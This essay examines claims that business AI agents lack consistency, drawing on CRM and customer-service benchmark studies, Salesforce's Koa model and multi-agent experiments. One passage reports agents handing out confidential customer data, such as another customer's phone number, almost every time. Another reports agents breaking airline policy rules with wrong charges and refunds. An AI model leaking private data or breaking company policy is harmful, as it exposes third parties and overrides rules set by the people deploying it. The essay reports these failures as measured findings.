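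Another finding by Hägele and colleagues supports Savarese's argument. They tested models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and found that the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. If newer models behave the same way, inconsistency will be a particular problem on the long, complex tasks that Savarese wants EGI to do.

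It is less clear how far consistent behaviour indicates a correct result. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents were right 90.2% of the time under conditions where they reliably chose the same tools in the same order, and 61.2% where they did not. But *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on hard tasks. Models behaved consistently in 61 pairings of a model with a hard task, and 52 of those ended in an answer scored as wrong, though some of the 52 were not clear cases of a model settling on a wrong answer.

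Savarese's definition excludes an agent that is consistently wrong, because EGI must be capable as well as consistent, and he counts alignment with business goals as part of capability. A company that tested only whether an agent behaves the same way each time would still accept one that is consistently wrong.

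## Does consistency lag behind capability, and do purpose-built systems supply it?

Savarese expects that more capable models will not become consistent on their own, and that systems built for business will be consistent. Researchers can test both these premises. His early evidence came from CRMArena, Salesforce's simulated workplace for agents. In *From Hype to Trust*, Salesforce reported that agents succeeded less than 65% of the time even with guided prompting, and concluded that businesses need purpose-built systems. Salesforce's *CRMArena Leaderboard* ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, first, at 64.3%. The model's scores on the nine customer service tasks ranged from 24.6% to 99.2%.

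### Limited ability or inconsistency?

In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), including Savarese, made the test broader and harder. They built two simulated companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers, and filled them with about 84,000 invented records. For each company they generated 100 versions of each of 19 tasks, such as routing a support case or spotting an invalid combination of products in a quote. They also included 480 requests for confidential information, for a total of 4,280 queries. Roughly two-thirds of the CRM professionals who tried the simulated companies rated them realistic or highly realistic.

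In the single-exchange version, the agent gets the whole request at once. In the longer version, another language model plays the user and gives out the details gradually, so the agent has to ask for what is missing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. Its success rates, in percent, were:

| Skill | Business seller, one exchange | Business seller, several | Consumer seller, one exchange | Consumer seller, several |
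|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out workflows | 83.0 | 54.5 | 90.0 | 40.0 |
| Querying databases | 57.6 | 38.3 | 64.9 | 35.9 |
| Checking policies | 41.0 | 27.0 | 42.0 | 25.8 |
| Reasoning about text | 34.7 | 20.7 | 36.2 | 19.8 |
| Average | 54.1 | 35.1 | 58.3 | 30.0 |

The paper's headline figures, 58% in one exchange and 35% over several, come from different companies. Within the consumer company, the figure fell further, from 58% to 30%.

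These averages can't show whether the agents were inconsistent, just as a score of 60% couldn't distinguish the steady agent A from the erratic agent B. The table does show uneven ability, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than twice as high on workflows as on reasoning about text. The drop in longer conversations also seems to come largely from a missing skill. Huang and colleagues read 20 of Gemini's failed conversations and found that in nine, the agent had not collected all the information it needed.

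The agents consistently mishandled confidential requests. With standard instructions, no model refused more than 3% of requests for information such as another customer's phone number. When the researchers told the agents to decline such requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24% of them in single exchanges, but its success on two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. GPT-4o mini refused 63% without getting worse at those tasks, though its success rate on them had been only 8.5%. These results support Savarese only because he counts obedience to company rules as part of consistency, since under the narrower definition an agent that gives away private data almost every time is almost perfectly consistent.

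All these models are now old. The nearest thing to a current result is in *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which Savarese also co-wrote. The paper uses CRMAgentBench, a set of 97 CRM tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and passes only if its actions, its answers and the resulting records are all correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash both passed 91%. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, passed 82% of the same tasks, so CRMAgentBench must be much easier than CRMArena-Pro, and the 91% can't be compared directly with the earlier 35%. Still, the failure rate halved between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5.

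Progress has also been uneven. On Tau2Bench, a customer service benchmark, GPT-4.1 solved 34.2% of telecom tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 95.8%, but on airline tasks scores rose only from 56.0% to 62.5%. Chen and colleagues ran every Tau2Bench task four times, enough for a rough measure of outcome consistency, but they reported the average. Salesforce's Agentic Benchmark for CRM scores agents on accuracy, cost, speed, trust and safety, and sustainability. It does not score consistency, which is odd because the company's chief scientist considers consistency as important as capability.

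### Reliability over two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

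Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over those 24 months. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can do a task in more ways. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability also lagged behind their accuracy.

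This is the best support Savarese has for his claim that capability does not bring consistency, but it doesn't cover everything he means by consistency. The newest models broke the rules of the airline simulation much less often than older ones, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. Most models handled failing tools and altered data formats well, but many still had trouble when a request was merely reworded.

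Calibration also improved, meaning that a model's stated confidence came closer to its actual success rate. Calibration alone is not enough for Savarese's plan to have people check the decisions an agent is unsure of. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people choose which tasks to check. The plan needs agents that are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Newer models had generally become better at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest were worse.

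The study covered only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and relied on a language model to judge rule violations. Where possible, the researchers used a temperature of zero, the setting that least randomizes a model's choice of words. Companies often use higher temperatures, so their agents may be less consistent than the ones tested.

The study's consistency score may also favor weak models. Under the outcome-consistency formula, an agent that passes a task 10% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that passes it half the time scores 0, and the score returns to 0.64 only at a 90% pass rate. A model can therefore become more useful while its consistency score falls. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models grew steadily more consistent as GAIA's tasks got harder, as one would expect if those models reliably failed the hardest tasks.

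### Where accuracy forces consistency

The same formula gives some support to the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. Let a be an agent's accuracy, its average success rate over all tasks. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of their average, so

outcome consistency ≥ (2a − 1)²

At 60% accuracy, consistency can be as low as agent B's 0.04. At 90% it must be at least 0.64, and at 99%, the level Savarese says business requires, at least 0.96. An agent that met his accuracy target could be only slightly inconsistent by this measure, though its costs could still vary widely and it could still fail on a rewording that the test did not include.

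Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that this is likely to remain true because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. The first point is sound, but the second is weaker from a company's point of view, because routine tasks such as processing refunds mostly don't get harder every year as benchmarks do. A general model could become accurate enough at a fixed, routine job that consistency stops being a separate concern.

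*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency with 544 easy questions, grouped in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they got credit only for being right across repeated tries and variants.

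Much of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only about 88.5% of the time if its tries are independent. The comparison between models is more informative, because nearly every model could solve nearly every family given several tries, but the share it solved consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. So on easy questions, the best models are also by far the most consistently correct. This doesn't contradict the Princeton result about small models, because Kelly and colleagues give no credit for failing the same way every time.

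The exam's scores don't transfer directly to office work. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models missed it at least once in four tries, which makes the exam harder than a random set of easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, while a CRM agent works mostly with text and records. But every question takes a single exchange with no tools, so the exam leaves out the long tasks on which agents have the most chances to go wrong. Savarese's prediction fits those long, open-ended tasks better than short ones.

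### Koa against general models

Salesforce's case for purpose-built systems now rests largely on Koa, the CRM model it launched in September 2026. Its researchers started with Nemotron-3-Super-120B, a model Nvidia publishes for others to adapt. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. A second model played the customer, imitated the software tools and judged the result. Koa's score was the share of the customer's questions it resolved, or zero if it made the same tool call twice in a row. An answer about a customer's own data counted only if it came from a successful tool call.

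Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce debuts Koa, a specialized model built to reason about CRM data*, reported from the launch that Koa had matched or beaten several leading general models on CRM tasks "with three times fewer errors". The paper by Chen and colleagues, dated three weeks later, is less flattering. These are success rates in percent:

| Test | Nemotron before training | Koa | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
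|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRMAgentBench | 79 | 87 | 82 | 91 |
| Salesforce tool calls, labelled by people | 81.9 | 84.8 | 78.2 | 78.8 |
| Salesforce tool calls, synthetic | 84.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 90.2 |
| Tau2Bench | 68.6 | 69.3 | 54.5 | 84.0 |

Koa beats GPT-5.5 on one of the four. It fails 15.2% of the time there and GPT-5.5 fails 21.2%, only about 1.4 times as often. The four-point gap on CRMAgentBench amounts to about four tasks out of 97 and could easily be chance, but so could much of Koa's lead over GPT-4.1. Training made no difference on the customer service part of that benchmark, where Koa and the untrained Nemotron both passed 77% and GPT-5.5 passed 92%.

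To isolate the effect of training on Salesforce's own kinds of task, Chen and colleagues also compared a version of the model trained only on public and general synthetic material with one that was then also trained on the Salesforce tasks. Success on the human-labelled tool calls rose from 82.5% to 84.2%, but accuracy on a public test of recognising when no available tool fits a request fell from 71.7% to 62.7%. The scoring rule rewards acting through tools, which may explain the drop. Recognising when not to use a tool is a large part of being dependable for an agent that can change a customer's records.

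So training for the job made a smaller model modestly better, and brought it close to much stronger general models on some tasks. That may well be useful, since Salesforce can run Koa on its own systems and control what it costs. But the paper reports only average success, so it doesn't show whether Koa is more consistent than its rivals. The rise from 19% to 88% reported for eVerse, Salesforce's simulator for training agents, is a gain over the agent's own earlier score. It shows that practice helped, but Salesforce would have to compare the trained agent with a current general model on the same tasks to show that practice was necessary.

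General models have improved quickly at paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This increase is hard to reconcile with Savarese's March 2026 statement that model performance was saturating, and it undercuts the idea that only business-specific systems can keep improving at business tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on most projects, and the index doesn't measure whether an agent that succeeds once would do so again.

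### Better search and better-organised agents

By 2026, Savarese's argument was more focused on the system around models than on training them. Salesforce's own research offers more support for this argument. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HERB, a simulated software company with 530 employees and 39,190 messages, documents, meeting transcripts and other items. A typical question asks for the employee IDs of everyone who reviewed a product plan. To answer it, an agent has to find the plan, trace the comments on it through Slack and meetings, and match the names to IDs. HERB also has 699 questions that can't be answered from the data, to test whether an agent will say so.

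The best agents scored 32.96 out of 100. The score combines a grade for written answers with a measure that gives partial credit for incomplete lists, so it isn't the percentage of questions they answered correctly. When Choubey and colleagues skipped the search and gave models all the files on the relevant product, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 76.55. They concluded that retrieval was the main bottleneck.

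HERB's results, which are from mid-2025, show that both search and the model matter. Given the same files, with no searching involved, Llama 3.1 405B scored only 18.20, so the choice of model made a difference of 58 points. The results therefore don't support the idea that companies with better search can stop paying for better models.

A company can also divide a job among several agents. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six programs that design such teams automatically. Most of the paper's Salesforce authors work on multi-agent systems. It compared the teams with asking one model the same question five times and taking the majority answer. The teams cost up to ten times as much and usually did no better, although some did help GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with very hard mathematics. The agents often collaborated little. In one program, agents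 running on GPT-5 agreed immediately more than 90% of the time. Another program often produced a team that simply asked one question three times and combined the answers. In *PACE* (2026), an audit of nine studies, five automated programs beat a single pass through one model in 28% to 50% of comparisons.

A team of agents designed by people did far better. Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote 588 problems in which several investors buy and sell shares, and the solver must work out who first or last reached a given profit. In their team, one agent identifies what the problem asks, others look up the prices, and others do the calculations for each investor separately. Ordinary code passes the work between them and picks the final answer. GPT-5 alone, taking the majority answer from five tries, got 57.0% of the problems right. In the team, it got 96.5% right at a similar cost.

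This is the strongest evidence for purpose-built systems, and it applies to consistency as well as ability. At 96.5% accuracy, outcome consistency can't be lower than about 0.86, and the steps that run as ordinary code give the same result every time. The team still needed a capable model. An open model from OpenAI improved only from 26.1% to 36.1%, and GPT-4o did not benefit because it kept making mistakes when looking up prices and calculating. Salesforce left this limitation out of its conference summary, which credits human-engineered systems in general with near-perfect accuracy.

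The researchers also designed the problems to suit a team, so they knew in advance which steps a solution needed. A company handling a refund has a similar advantage, because it has already written down the procedure and can put most of it into code. It has much less of that advantage in a contract negotiation, or in writing the financial analyst's report that Savarese used to explain what EGI would do.
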